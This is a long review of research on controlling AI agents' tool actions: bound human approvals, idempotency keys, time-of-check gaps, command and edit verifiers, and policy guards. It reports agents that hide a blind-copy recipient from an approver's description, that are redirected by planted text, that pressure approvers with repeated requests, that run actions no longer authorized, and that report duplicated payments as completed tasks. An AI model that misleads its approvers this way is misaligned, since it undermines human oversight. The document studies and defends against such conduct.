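| Range across models | 0% | 0% to 39% |

For this mix of harmful requests, the remaining harm h(1 − c) falls from 0.70h to 0.02h, a factor of 35. For example, one user asked for a report to go to their boss, but the agent's call also sent a blind copy to another address. The agent's description left out the blind copy. At temperature 0, all 15 models approved the call when shown the description, and all 15 refused it when shown the trusted screen.

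The test's design accounts for part of the contrast, because an approver cannot see what the agent has left out of a description, and one harmful request had exactly the same description as a harmless one. The trusted screen performed worst, at 88%, when the wrong value was visible but plausible, such as an account number with two digits swapped.

Placeholder text in the test materials caused most of the false refusals. The researchers had replaced the bodies of emails and files with strings such as "<report placeholder>", which appeared on the trusted screen but not in the agent's description. Of the 103 refusals of harmless requests, 88 cited the placeholder, and without those the false alarm rate would be about 2%. The placeholders can't explain the high catch rate, though. Only 81 of the 1,348 refusals of harmful requests mentioned one, and the catch rate would still be 92% if all 81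 counted as misses.

In the earlier example of 10,000 proposed actions, a false alarm rate of 16% would stop 1,584 acceptable actions, compared with 198 at 2%. Ordinary actions should cause fewer false alarms than these near misses, which the researchers designed to resemble unacceptable actions.

### What the experiments did not support

ASU asks for approval on a phone so that a compromised computer cannot produce it. In the experiments, the phone had no measurable benefit over showing the same trusted screen on the agent's own computer. The two gave identical results in 137 of 140 comparisons across scripted scenarios, and they matched in every test based on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted text is meant to redirect the agent. The three exceptions occurred because only the phone version offered an option to allow similar actions. No experiment tampered with the computer's display,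 so none could have shown the phone's main advantage. The argument for using a phone rests on the possibility of such tampering and on the value of a signature that a third party can check.

The trusted screen's protection also depends on whether the approver uses it. In AgentDojo tests where the agent described its actions falsely, 54% of attacks succeeded when the approver saw only the description. With the trusted screen, 3% got past a simulated approver that compared the screen with the task. But 54% still got past one that accepted the agent's text whenever it was visible, and removing the text cut that rate to 5%. Once the 15 language models had the trusted fields, removing the agent's text changed at most two of 34 decisions for any model.

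Kodathala and colleagues simulated all the approvers and assumed their error rates, so the results show how the design responds to different kinds of approver. They don't measure how often people would catch a wrong action, and people may skim a screen that contains more information.

Limiting the number of approval requests helped only partly. An agent that kept asking still got an imperfect simulated approver to approve a harmful action in 45% to 60% of sessions. An approval screen also can't protect against actions that the policy allows without approval.

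### Authorizing an effect as well as a text

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, July 2026) also ties authorization to one exact action, but uses a different method. ASU has a person or a model review the whole call, whereas Context-to-Execution Integrity (CXI) checks the parts of the call against a policy written in advance. The policy can require trusted records, including a person's approval.

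Before an action runs, CXI assembles a manifest containing the action's digest, the account it will run under, the state of the target system, the policy version, and the evidence for each protected field, such as a recipient or a file path. Three kinds of authorization must all refer to this manifest. The first covers each protected field, whose value must come from a trusted source or pass a check made for that field. The second covers the effect of any content that the tool will interpret, such as code or a database command. The third covers the call itself and is a single-use permission that the software consumes before it allows execution.

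A path copied from an error log can fill a file-path field after a check, but the word "approved" in the same log cannot fill an approval field. The word can still appear in a comment, where it does not authorize the action.

The same patch can do different things when applied to different versions of a program, so approving its text alone does not determine its effect. CXI therefore authorizes the effect, which is the change the patch would make to one particular version, including the affected paths and the old and new contents of each file. If the version changes, the same patch needs fresh authorization.

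In 400 episodes of coding work, the agent completed 231 tasks safely. In 73 episodes the software could not parse the model's output, and in 61 the effect was not authorized. In the remaining 35, an authorized action ran but the task still failed, because an action can match its authorization exactly and still be the wrong one. Santos-Grueiro observed no execution with an unauthorized field, effect or call. If the 266 episodes in which an action ran were a random sample of real use, the true rate of such executions could still be as high as about 1.1%, at 95% confidence.

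CXI's guarantee also depends on a correct policy and on routing every action through the gate. Writing the policy takes considerable work. The 24 tool endpoints in the evaluation had 149 fields, of which 85 needed protection, and the policies came with 141 tests of their checks. A first audit found 18 problems, nine of high severity. The problems included free-text fields that allowed too much latitude and content whose effects the policy did not cover.

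### Which fields may vary

Storing the call prevents variation in the model's output from changing the action between approval and execution. But if the agent writes the action again, perhaps because it has revised its work or because the task recurs, the new version may need its own approval. "The report is attached" and "Please find the report attached" have different digests, so approval of one does not cover the other. In *Agenra*, even identical content needs a fresh approval if the system has registered it under a new handle, the internal reference that calls use for it.

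Suppose that an agent sends regular status emails during a long job. From one email to the next, the recipient stays the same 98% of the time, the attachment 95%, the subject 60% and the body 5%, all independently. These figures are illustrative, though in Yagubyan's office tasks, too, fewer than 5% of final messages matched exactly between runs. If a_i is the chance that field i stays the same, an approval for repeated use that fixes a set of fields F will cover this share of later emails:

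coverage = Π_{i in F} a_i

| Fields that the approval fixes | Later emails covered | New requests per 50 emails |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient, attachment, subject, body | 2.8% | about 49 |
| Recipient, attachment, subject | 55.9% | about 22 |
| Recipient, attachment | 93.1% | about 3 |

The last row spares the user nearly all the interruptions, but nobody reviews the subject or the body. If the agent put a confidential figure in the body, the approval would cover that email too. A designer therefore has to consider what harm a field can cause as well as how often it changes. Recipients rarely need to vary, and a wrong one can do great damage, so they are good candidates for exact matching. The body is harder because its wording usually varies harmlessly, but its content can still cause harm.

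A standard form deals with differences that have no effect, such as the order of the fields. Other variation needs explicit bounds, and existing designs set them in different places:

| Design | What stays fixed | What may vary |
|---|---|---|
| Card payment of unknown final amount (European Banking Authority) | The payee | The amount, up to the approved maximum |
| Exact permit (*Agenra*) | The operation and all its arguments | Nothing |
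| ASU grant (Kodathala and colleagues) | Recipients, accounts, paths, web addresses and every other field not expressly freed | The amount, up to a cap, and free text, up to a length |
| CXI policy (Santos-Grueiro) | Exact values or effects where the policy demands them | Values that pass a rule for their field, and text that the tool treats only as data |

A user of ASU creates a grant by ticking "allow similar" on the approval screen. The gateway, not the agent, derives the grant from the approved call, and the user's signature covers the grant's terms. The grant applies to one tool in one session, with an expiry and limits on the number of uses and the total amount. The length limit on free text does not restrict what the agent writes, and the Tamarin proofs do not cover this text.

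Grants helped or hurt depending on the approver. In one scenario, a later email was addressed to a new recipient. When a simulated approver read the main fields with occasional slips, the grant cut the share of these emails that got through from 20% to zero, because the gateway enforced the approved recipient. When the approver sometimes approved without reading, the grant raised that share from 30% to 70%, because a careless approval of the grant also covered its later uses.

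## What goes wrong when an approved action is retried or the world changes

A bound approval determines exactly which call the system sends, but the effect can still differ from what the person agreed to. A retry can repeat the effect, and the file or account the call acts on can change before the call arrives.

### How a server recognises a repeated request

Suppose an agent asks a bank to transfer $500 and the request times out. The request may never have reached the bank, it may still be on its way, or the bank may have made the transfer but its reply got lost. The agent can't tell these cases apart from the timeout alone. If it tries again, the customer may pay twice, and if it gives up, the payee may get nothing.

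An idempotency key removes the dilemma. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. The client attaches a unique string, the key, to its request, and the server stores the key with the result. If another request arrives with the same key, the server returns the stored result instead of paying again. The payments company Stripe also rejects a request that reuses a key with different parameters. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that if the server executes each key at most once, resending a request under the same key until the server acknowledges it produces exactly one effect in all three cases.

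Ordinary programs can meet this condition easily. A program creates the key once and saves it with the request, so after a crash it can send the same request with the same key. If the program needs random values, frameworks for recoverable workflows record them and reuse them on a rerun.

### A payment that crosses a crash

When an agent retries an action, it writes the request again, so the retry may not match the original. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, March 2026) describes a payment that goes wrong this way. A user asks an agent to transfer $500 to Bob. The agent makes up a reference number and the bank pays. The agent then crashes while confirming the receipt, and its framework restores it from a checkpoint, a saved copy of its state, from before the transfer. The restored agent has no record of having paid, so it writes the transfer again with a new reference number, and the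 bank treats it as a new payment. Bob receives $1,000 under one approval, and the bank's records show two ordinary transfers.

Zheng and colleagues reproduced this with Claude Code running on the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank that detected duplicates by reference number. The agent paid twice in all ten runs with a restore and in none of the ten runs without one. Ten runs of one model can't show how often this happens in practice, but the researchers found complaints about repeated tool calls or other leftover side effects in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed.

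Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also let it reuse a single-use approval. In the same experiments, an agent was restored to the point just after it had received such an approval. A service that checked only the approval's signature accepted it again in both attempts, while a service that kept its own list of used approvals rejected every reuse. The record of used approvals therefore has to be stored where the restore does not roll it back.

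Even a list of used approvals can fail to prevent a repeated action if the system issues more than one approval for the same confirmation. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a person's confirmation into a single-use token. If the agent submits a payment and the bank's reply gets lost, the agent may ask again and receive a second token for the same confirmation. The customer then pays twice, even though each token works only once. The paper's remedy, CapLease, keeps a permanent record of the confirmation, the action and the number of executions allowed. It derives the idempotency key from that record, so every retry carries the same key.

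*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) instead computes the key from the agent's identity and the action's type, content and time interval. The model doesn't set the key here either, but a reworded payment note or a retry in the next interval would produce a new key. A key that comes from the approval record avoids both problems. Neither design can guarantee a single payment if the bank ignores keys. In that case, CapLease can still limit how many executions it admits, but it can't determine whether the bank has paid if a reply gets lost.

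### How often agents repeat an action

Li measured duplicates in 25,930 simulated episodes with nine recent models. The agents worked with six services, including billing, email and software deployment, while the test software injected faults and kept a ledger of every effect that occurred. In the original setup, only billing and one social network accepted idempotency keys. In a second setup, every action that needed a key could carry one. For the four models that Li tested in both, the share of episodes with a duplicate effect was:

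| What happened to the request | Few services accept keys | All services accept keys |
|---|---|---|
| It took effect, but the reply got lost | 9% | 4% |
| It took effect, but the server reported an error | 21% | 6% |
| It was still in transit and took effect later | 61% | 9% |
| Half of a batch took effect | 25% | 0% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% | 7% |

When a reply was lost, the strongest models checked whether the action had taken effect before retrying, and duplicated it in only 0.5% of episodes even without keys. This check fails when the original request is still in transit, because the action hasn't taken effect yet. The agent then sends a second request, and both take effect.

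Li proves that checking alone cannot solve this, however often it is done. A request might be lost, or it might take effect after a long delay. Until the delay ends, every look-up returns the same result in both cases. An agent that always completes the task when the request is lost must resend it by some time T. If the delay is longer than T plus the time an effect takes to become visible, the agent also resends the delayed request, and the action happens twice. Waiting works only if the longest possible delay is known. In simulations with delays of 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour before the look-up produced the correct single effect in 84% of episodes, which took 50 minutes on average. Keys, attached automatically by software, raised this to 94% and cut the time to 1.5 minutes.

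The remaining duplicates came from agents that did not send the same key with every attempt. When a request was in transit and the agent resent it with the original key, none of 432 retries caused a duplicate. Duplicates did result from 68% of the 56 retries where the first attempt had no key, and from both retries where the agent invented a new key. These agents reused keys far more reliably than the restored agent in the bank example, probably because their earlier call was still in their context. A restore erases that call, which is a good reason for the surrounding software to store the key.

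When software beneath the model automatically retried failed requests, the share of episodes that produced the correct effect exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. Most duplicates raised no error. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so a person reading the report would have had no reason to check further.

Duplicates were less common when the agent had no way to look up an action (13%) than when it did (28% to 31%), because the strongest agents referred 87% of the cases they could not look up to a human operator. That operator was simulated and always knew what had happened. A real approver who sees a second request for the same $500 may not know whether the first one went through.

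### Replay the result or open a new branch

Zheng and colleagues propose ACRFence, a defence that keeps a log of irreversible calls outside the agent. After a restore, a small language model compares each new call with the log, checking fields that express intent, such as the amount and the recipient, and ignoring differences in others, such as reference numbers. If the intent is the same, ACRFence returns the recorded result without executing the call. If the intent has changed, it blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch, a separate continuation from the checkpoint. Zheng and colleagues had not yet built or tested ACRFence. Its weak point is the comparison, because if the model mistakes a second, intended payment for a retry, that payment will not be made.

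*Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) proves that a request for a new branch has to be explicit. Suppose a workflow pauses for approval, a person answers yes, and the action runs. A second yes then arrives for the same pause. The action should run again if the person wants to rerun the workflow from that point, but not if the second yes is a duplicate of the first message. A system that receives identical messages in both cases can't respond correctly to both, so the message needs a marker that distinguishes a retry from a new branch.

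Khan's August 2026 paper sets out a contract for software that pauses and resumes workflows, with six main properties:

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Prefix continuation | Work continues from the last permanently saved state |
| Effect exactly-once | Crashes and pauses never make an effect occur twice on one branch |
| Fork determinism | Each new branch follows the answer that the person gave for it |
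| Checkpoint validity | The software refuses to save a malformed state |
| Consume-once | A pause accepts one answer, and a stray repeat has no effect |
| Recovery determinism | The same saved record always leads to the same recovery decision |

Khan wrote a reference model of the contract in TLA+, a language for specifying systems. An automatic checker explored all 7.4 million states of a ten-task version and found no violations, and a separate proof covers workflows of any length. This shows that one design can satisfy all six properties together, but not that any existing framework does. Khan therefore tested five frameworks, in versions current in July 2026, mostly using fixed scripts without a language model.

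LangGraph and CrewAI repeated completed work after a crash, contrary to their documentation. LlamaIndex Workflows also repeated some steps, but its documentation warns about this. Pydantic-graph could not resume after a crash mid-step, which prevented duplicates.

The approval step itself also failed. When a person went back to an approval in LangGraph and gave a different answer, the framework applied the first answer and ran the action again. This happened in all 80 runs with live Claude models. When 16 processes answered the same pending approval at the same moment, the action ran 16 times in all ten trials. The approval stayed open while the action ran, so a slow action left more time for duplicates.

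Khan's repair, a package called REMIT, can record in a shared database that a process has claimed the approval before the action starts. With this option on, two competing processes produced exactly one action in every one of ten trials on each of two databases. The option is off by default because LangGraph makes the same call to inspect a paused workflow as to resume it, so with the option on, an inspection would use up the approval. REMIT's contract also doesn't cover systems outside the framework, so a payment still needs an idempotency key in case the bank's reply is lost.

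### When the world changes between check and use

The look-up that misses a request in transit is one case of a wider problem, in which a check is correct when it happens but out of date when the action runs. Suppose a user reads a cleanup script and approves the command that runs it, but another program rewrites the script before the command runs. The command's text is unchanged, so its digest still matches the approval, even though the command now deletes different files. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) gap. The same gap causes an edit to land on the wrong lines when the file has shifted since the check.

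*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories for flaws that the makers of three agent products have since fixed. In 12, the approval never covered what the product executed. In the other five, something changed after the approval. One of those five matches the script example, because the content of an approved script changed. The fix compares the script with a snapshot from the time of approval. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, finds the same pattern in permissions, plugins and tool registrations, which are checked once and then trusted indefinitely.

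Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built the first benchmark for this problem in agents, TOCTOU-Bench. They took 66 tasks that need at least two tool calls from AgentDojo and judged by hand whether an early call read something that a later call assumed was unchanged. They found such a gap in 56 tasks. They then tried three countermeasures with GPT-4o as the agent:

- A model rewrote the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. The number of plans with a gap fell only from 55 to 53.
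- A monitor watched for risky pairs of tool calls. It recognised 25% of the gaps in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% of those in the agent's own plans.
- A tool fuser merged risky pairs into single calls, which removed the model's thinking time between them. In the Slack tasks, the average gap shrank from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

With all three in place, the share of executed runs with a gap fell from 12% to 8%, and the average gap fell from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds. The change in share is hard to interpret because it amounts to a fall from about eight tasks to about five, yet 55 of the 66 original plans had a gap. The share may include only the gaps that the monitor recognised, since 14% of 55 is also about eight. The study also counted opportunities for harm, not cases in which a change caused harm.

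The shorter gap is the stronger result, at least against accidental changes. If changes arrive at random at a rate of λ per second, the chance of at least one during a gap of t seconds is

P(change) = 1 − exp(−λt)

A file that changes once an hour on average has about a 0.05% chance of changing during a gap of 1.77 seconds, and a 0.002% chance during a gap of 0.08 seconds. If the agent waits ten minutes for a person's approval, the chance is about 15%. This gap is much longer than the ones the tool fuser closes, so the system needs to check again after the person answers. An attacker who can choose when to make the change may succeed even within a very short gap.

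### Checking at the moment of execution

One option is to leave the recheck to the agent. Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks in which an approval, or a fact it depended on, changed partway through, and instructed them to act only while both still held. In 25 of 36 runs without any notice of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task through an action that was no longer authorized. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 30. With a notice, these counts fell to one and zero. A tool for looking up the current status reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's count to two, but Sonnet often did not use it, and its count fell only to 22.

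Even a careful agent can miss a change made after its last check. The service that performs the update can catch such a change by checking and writing in one indivisible step. For example, it can update a ticket only if the ticket is still at version 7. Santos-Grueiro's design, commit-time authorization, extends this check to the approval, because a manager can withdraw it without altering the ticket.

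The service must also check that a single approval is both live and valid for the current version. Suppose approval 3 covers version 7 of a ticket. The ticket moves to version 8, and a manager gives approval 4 for that version and then withdraws it. Separate checks for a live approval and a current version could both pass, because approval 3 is still live and version 8 is current, even though no live approval covers version 8.

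Santos-Grueiro compared the defences on 24 constructed cases, half of them authorized:

| Defence | Authorized actions completed | Unauthorized actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Recheck of the target just before the write | 12 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Full check and write in one step | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

The simple recheck did badly partly because it covered only the target and not the approval. It also missed every change between the recheck and the write. The cases illustrate how the defences work and do not estimate how often such changes occur.

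Strict checks can also stop harmless actions. In tests with LangChain, the check tied each approval to a version of the whole ticket, so a change to a field the agent had not read led to three or four refusals per model. The agent's own changes can also cause refusals. All five models requested two changes to one ticket together. Both were approved at version 7, but the first change moved the ticket to version 8. LangChain carried out the second change without the check and refused it with the check. Whether that refusal is a false alarm depends on whether the person meant to approve the two changes as a pair.

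The service that performs the write must support the one-step check, just as it must support idempotency keys. If a different service stores the approval, that service can issue a short-lived, single-use reservation, but withdrawing the approval may then have no effect until the reservation expires. Like CXI, the check works only if the policy is complete and every write goes through the check, and it can't take back information that has already left the system.

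## Fixed-rule checks before an action runs

The one-step check of a ticket's version is a deterministic check, a fixed rule or program whose result depends only on the action and the state it reads. The agent may propose a different call on every run, but the check applies the same rule to each one.

A fixed rule gives the same result for the same call and state, so an agent that repeats a blocked call will be blocked again unless the state has changed. But a harmful call that the rule misses will also keep getting through until someone fixes the rule. Before enforcing a rule, developers can run it on recorded calls to see exactly which ones it would have blocked.

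Some fixed rules test whether an action can work as written. Others test whether the agent may take it.

### Can the command run?

Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested checks of the first kind on shell commands and code edits. Althoubi fixed the correct effect of each trial in advance. The action could succeed, fail cleanly by showing the agent a refusal or an error so that it could try again, or fail silently by having the wrong effect without raising an error.

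The command test contained 9,930 commands for 482 tools installed on one Linux machine. The 1,986 valid ones came from tldr, a collection of example commands that people write and maintain. Althoubi made the other 7,944 by mutation, or deliberately damaging valid commands. A quarter of these damaged commands named a program that did not exist, a quarter broke the shell's grammar, a quarter used a long option (such as `--colour`) that the tool lacked, and a quarter used a short option (such as `-q`) that it lacked.

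The verifier, a program that inspects each command without running it, makes three checks:

- The syntax check passes the command to the shell's own parser, in a mode that reads commands but does not execute them.
- The program check looks for the named program on the machine.
- The option check compares each option with a list extracted from the tool's help text and manual. About 9% of tools yield no list, and for those the verifier abstains and lets the command through.

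| Checks in use | Invalid commands caught | Valid commands flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Program only | 25.5% | 0% |
| Syntax and program | 50.0% | 0% |
| Syntax, program and long options | 73.5% | 2.3% |
| All three | 95.8% | 10.0% |
| All three, abstaining on ambiguous options | 95.8% | 7.0% |

All 198 false alarms came from the option check, and in each case the tool accepted an option that the verifier had failed to extract from the help text. The refinement in the last row abstains on options with one dash and several characters, such as `-rn`, because they may be a single option or several one-letter options combined. These had caused 29.8% of the false alarms. Abstaining did not lower the catch rate, but only because none of the invalid options in the test had that form. An agent could invent one, and the refined verifier would not flag it.

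The syntax and program checks were bound to score perfectly, because Althoubi confirmed that the damaged commands were invalid using the same parser and program look-up that the verifier uses. The option check caught 91.6% of invalid options, and its test also relied on the same help texts as the verifier. These results show how completely the verifier covers known kinds of error, but none of the invalid commands came from an agent, so the results don't show how often it would catch the errors that agents make. Althoubi did test 42 commands written by a Claude model, but all of them were valid.

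The verifier raised no false alarms in testing, but it may raise some in real use because its parser rejects incomplete fragments and its program look-up misses aliases and functions defined in the user's shell. Althoubi recommends that the verifier abstain in these cases. Otherwise, the command should be blocked if the syntax or program check fails, while uncertainty about an option should produce only a warning. Once the verifier has read a tool's help text, it takes a median of 2.55 milliseconds per command, which is fast enough to run every time.

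### Most flags are wrong when errors are rare

In Althoubi's test, 98.2% of the refined verifier's flags were correct. But four out of five commands in the test were invalid, and an agent at work makes far fewer mistakes. Suppose that an agent issues 10,000 commands, of which 2% are invalid:

| | Invalid | Valid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 192 | 686 | 878 |
| Let through | 8 | 9,114 | 9,122 |
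| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 192 of the 878 flags are correct, or roughly one in five. With c for the catch rate, f for the false alarm rate and h for the share of invalid commands,

share of flags that are correct = ch / (ch + f(1 − h))

At c = 0.958 and f = 0.07, half the flags would be correct only if about 6.8% of commands were invalid.

The 2% is in line with *Agentic Repository Mining*, a 2026 study of agents that explored code repositories, in which between 1.7% and 2.2% of shell calls ended in an error. Some of the failed commands may have been valid. In *Terminal Agents*, Bin, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found far fewer purely formal mistakes. With one model on four benchmarks, failures that matched patterns such as bad syntax, an unknown program or a wrong argument rounded to 0.0%. Even at 0.05%, the verifier would flag about five invalid commands and 700 valid ones.

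The two exact checks do not have this problem. If the 200 invalid commands had the same mix of errors as the test, these checks would block 100 of them and no valid commands. The option check would then flag another 92, along with 686 valid commands. A false flag does little harm if it is only a note to the agent. If every flag required a person's confirmation, however, there would be 778 interruptions to find 92 mistakes, most of which the tool would have rejected anyway.

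Many invalid commands do little harm because they fail with a visible error. In a test of agents that automate office software, *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) found similar rates of tool errors in successful and failed tasks, which suggests that agents usually recover from them. *ReTerm* (2026), which trains agents to recover from mistakes, also found that trained agents recovered more often from wrongly used commands than from errors in planning, implementation, verification and resource management, where recovery rates were at most 32%. Checking in advance matters more for a script of several lines, because the shell may run the first lines before it reaches a malformed one.

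### Edits that land in the wrong place

Edits to files can do more damage, because a misplaced edit often raises no error. Suppose an agent reads a file and decides to replace lines 40 to 52, but another program adds a line near the top before the edit arrives. Lines 40 to 52 still exist, so the editor replaces them. This overwrites the line just before the intended passage and leaves the passage's last line in place.

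An edit can instead quote the code to be replaced. If that code has changed, the quotation no longer matches and the edit fails visibly. Like the version number in a one-step check, the quotation records the state that the agent assumed.

Althoubi's second test measured the difference with 640 edits to 224 Python files. Each edit had a correct final file, which Althoubi constructed first. The test then expressed the edit in several formats and disturbed the file by changing its indentation or by adding or deleting lines above the target. This gave 23,040 trials in all. The results after a disturbance were:

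| How the edit finds its place | Applied correctly | Silently misapplied |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted code, exact match | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quoted code, ignoring differences in spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| Quoted code, approximate match | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Diff (quotes the lines around the change) | 37.5% to 53.6% | 0% |
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |

The figures for line numbers are for a shift of one line. Even in undisturbed files, 12.7% of edits that named a function to replace changed a different function with the same name. Althoubi repeated part of the test with 55 edits to a widely used Python library, and edits that used line numbers failed silently every time. The test did not measure how often files shift during an agent's work, so these rates don't show how often edits would fail overall.

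The safety of quoted code also depends on how the editing software handles ambiguous matches. If the quoted passage appears twice in the file and the software takes the first match, exact matching silently misapplies 2.0% of edits. When an edit changes several places at once, the silent failure rate of approximate matching rises from 2.3% to 39.3%, because each place has less quoted text to identify it.

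Althoubi's remedy, Robust-Apply, refuses an edit if the quoted passage is too short. Otherwise it looks for a single match that is exact or differs only in spacing. If there is none, it accepts an approximate match only if the similarity is at least 0.90 and exceeds that of the second-best match by at least 0.20. In 8,320 trials it silently misapplied one edit. However, it applied only 51% of single edits after a disturbance, compared with 98% for ordinary approximate matching. An agent can usually recover from a refusal by reading the file again and writing a new edit, but it has no reason to check the file after a silent failure.

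### Is the agent allowed to do it?

A command that would run without errors may still be forbidden. The simplest permission rules are lists. A deny list blocks every call that matches an entry and allows the rest, so it fails when an agent can get the same effect with a different command. For instance, a list that blocks `rm -rf` does not stop `find . -delete`, which also deletes everything in a folder. An allow list blocks every call that isn't on it, so it stops unforeseen commands even when they are harmless. It can still permit too much if an entry is too broad, since an agent that may run any Python program can do almost anything the user's account can.

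*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) combines both kinds of list and estimates how common such limits are. Of 6,145 agent configuration files in public code repositories, fewer than 1% declared any permission limits, compared with 33% of the files that define automated build jobs. Madatha calls the count fragile because it rests on 31 confirmed cases. Developers may also set limits that they don't publish.

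Lists judge each call on its own, while many real rules depend on earlier events. A shop may allow a refund only if the order belongs to the customer and the customer has confirmed the amount. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, write such policies in Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs. Their policies contain permits, requirements and forbids, and the guard combines them as follows:

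allow = (at least one permit holds) and (every requirement holds) and (no forbid holds) and (no rule fails to evaluate)

By default, the guard blocks any call that lacks a permit or has a missing record. Rules can depend on earlier events, for example by requiring the agent to look up an order before changing it. The guard uses facts only from the database and its own log, so a claim in a web page or email that the customer has agreed does not count.

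The researchers tested the guard on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers under a written policy. Five models from the Qwen family carried out at least 33 forbidden calls without the guard and none with it. Task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when a blocked agent learned only that its call had not run. When the guard also named the broken rule and suggested a remedy, success was 70.9%, and the remaining difference could be due to chance.

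The zero follows from a proof that the guard lets through only what the formal policy allows. The proof assumes the guard sees every call and receives accurate facts. It can't show that the formal policy matches the written one. The researchers also had the largest of the five models compare all the agents' actions, including its own, with the written policy. It flagged 6.5% of guarded conversations, down from 9.7% without the guard. Some of these flags were mistaken, and others involved requirements the formal policy left out.

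Strict rules can also block most useful work. In a second benchmark, Sankar and colleagues let agents read data but not change it. The success rate of attacks that directly instructed the agent to do something harmful fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. Telecom was the only area where success on ordinary tasks did not fall, because those tasks rarely required a change.

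Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, show the same drawback with a different rule. Their guard blocks any call that hand-written rules offer no good enough way to undo. Average task scores rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of six models and three kinds of customer service. The strongest model's score fell from 0.66 to 0.54 on airline tasks and from 0.38 to 0.17 on retail tasks. The rule doesn't consider whether the customer has asked for the change, so it also blocks legitimate changes.

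### Letting a model write the rules

Policies are usually written for people, and turning them into code by hand takes time. A language model can translate them into code once, before the agent starts, so that the checks stay the same while the agent works. Any error in the translation will then recur whenever the faulty check is applied.

In *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), a model proposed 79 rules from an airline's policy and 53 from a retailer's. A structural defect that an ordinary program could detect appeared in 37% of the airline rules and 13% of the retailer rules. For example, the retailer's policy says that an agent must authenticate the customer before doing anything else. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication was complete, including the tools that perform it, so no conversation could have got past the first step.

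When there is no record of the customer's answer, the rule "Block the refund if the customer has refused" lets the refund through, while "Block the refund until the customer has agreed" stops it. NOMOS therefore prefers the second form for confirmations and authorizations.

Other rules are well formed but have the wrong meaning. A telecom policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the model turned this into a rule against requesting payment while a bill was overdue. The researchers found the error by replaying the rule over recorded conversations. It would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that had ended successfully.

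After these repairs, the share of database changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer. Yu and colleagues measured this with a separate set of hand-written rules. The reduction is smaller if one "yes" from the customer can cover several changes, since the starting rates are then 36.8% and 13.6%. The guarded airline agent made 116 changes instead of 353. It still performed at least as well, and its chance of solving the same task in all three runs rose from 23% to 37%. Success on retail tasks did not change significantly. More than half of the retailer's remaining violations involved two clauses for which the model had written no rule.

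*Think Before You Act* (October 2026) introduced JevAct, which divides the policy between code and a second model. Suppose an airline allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, or later if the ticket is in business class, the airline has cancelled the flight, or insurance covers the reason. In advance, a model writes code that calculates facts such as the hours since booking. The model also writes yes-or-no questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer asked for the cancellation, and a logical rule that combines the answers. When the agent proposes a cancellation, the code runs and a separate model called Kev gives each question a probability. An answer counts as "no" only if the probability of "yes" is at most 5%.

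If the proposal fails, JevAct discards it, returns the reason to the agent and requests another. After two rejections, the next proposal runs without a check. The agent therefore gets a chance to correct itself, but a forbidden call can still run even though the code is deterministic.

A comparison on 50 airline tasks, with GPT-4.1 as the agent and one run per task, separates the contributions of the parts:

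| Gate | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Code and Kev's questions | 72% |
| Code only | 68% |
| Kev's questions only | 57% |
| Every change sent back once, without a check | 50% |

The fixed code alone produces most of the gain. The full gate adds four points, or two tasks. The result does not hold for every agent. With gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, sending every change back for a second look helped as much as the full gate. In the main airline test, the share of tasks solved in all three runs rose for four of six agents and fell for two.

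JevAct did better on telecom tasks, where that share rose for all eight agents, by 16.9 points on average. For these tasks it also had a check that sends the agent back if it tries to end the conversation before completing the troubleshooting steps. This check relies on Kev's judgement, and it improves persistence more than it prevents harmful actions. The telecom gain disappeared when a different model played the customer. On a general test of tool use without a written policy, where JevAct uses only generic questions, all nine agents improved, by 0.1 to 9.6 points.

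### When a permitted action is not what the user meant

A gate that enforces a policy can miss a large share of mistakes even when it works as designed. JevAct examines 260 proposed changes to airline bookings, 101 of which were labelled incorrect. Of those 101, 42 passed every compiled question, because the questions cover the airline's policy and not the particular customer's request. For example, if a customer has two reservations that qualify for cancellation, the policy does not determine which one the customer wants to cancel. In a replay of all 260 changes, checks using Kev's answers caught 32 of the incorrect ones (32%) and wrongly flagged two of the 159 correct ones.

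Validity checks also can't ensure that an action is the right one. Althoubi's verifier would pass a well-formed command that deletes the wrong folder, and Robust-Apply can insert faulty code in the correct place.

Mistakes of this kind are common. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs of coding agents using models from 2025 and identified the error that decided each failure. In 57.9% of the runs, the agent had ignored or misread available information. The most common single cause, at 30.7%, was an unverified assumption about the task or the machine. In one run, a command that should have moved the agent into a code repository failed without printing a message. The agent assumed it was in the right folder and built an entire website in the wrong one. The first error message came 21 steps later. A check of syntax, programs and options would not have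 stopped any of the steps in between.

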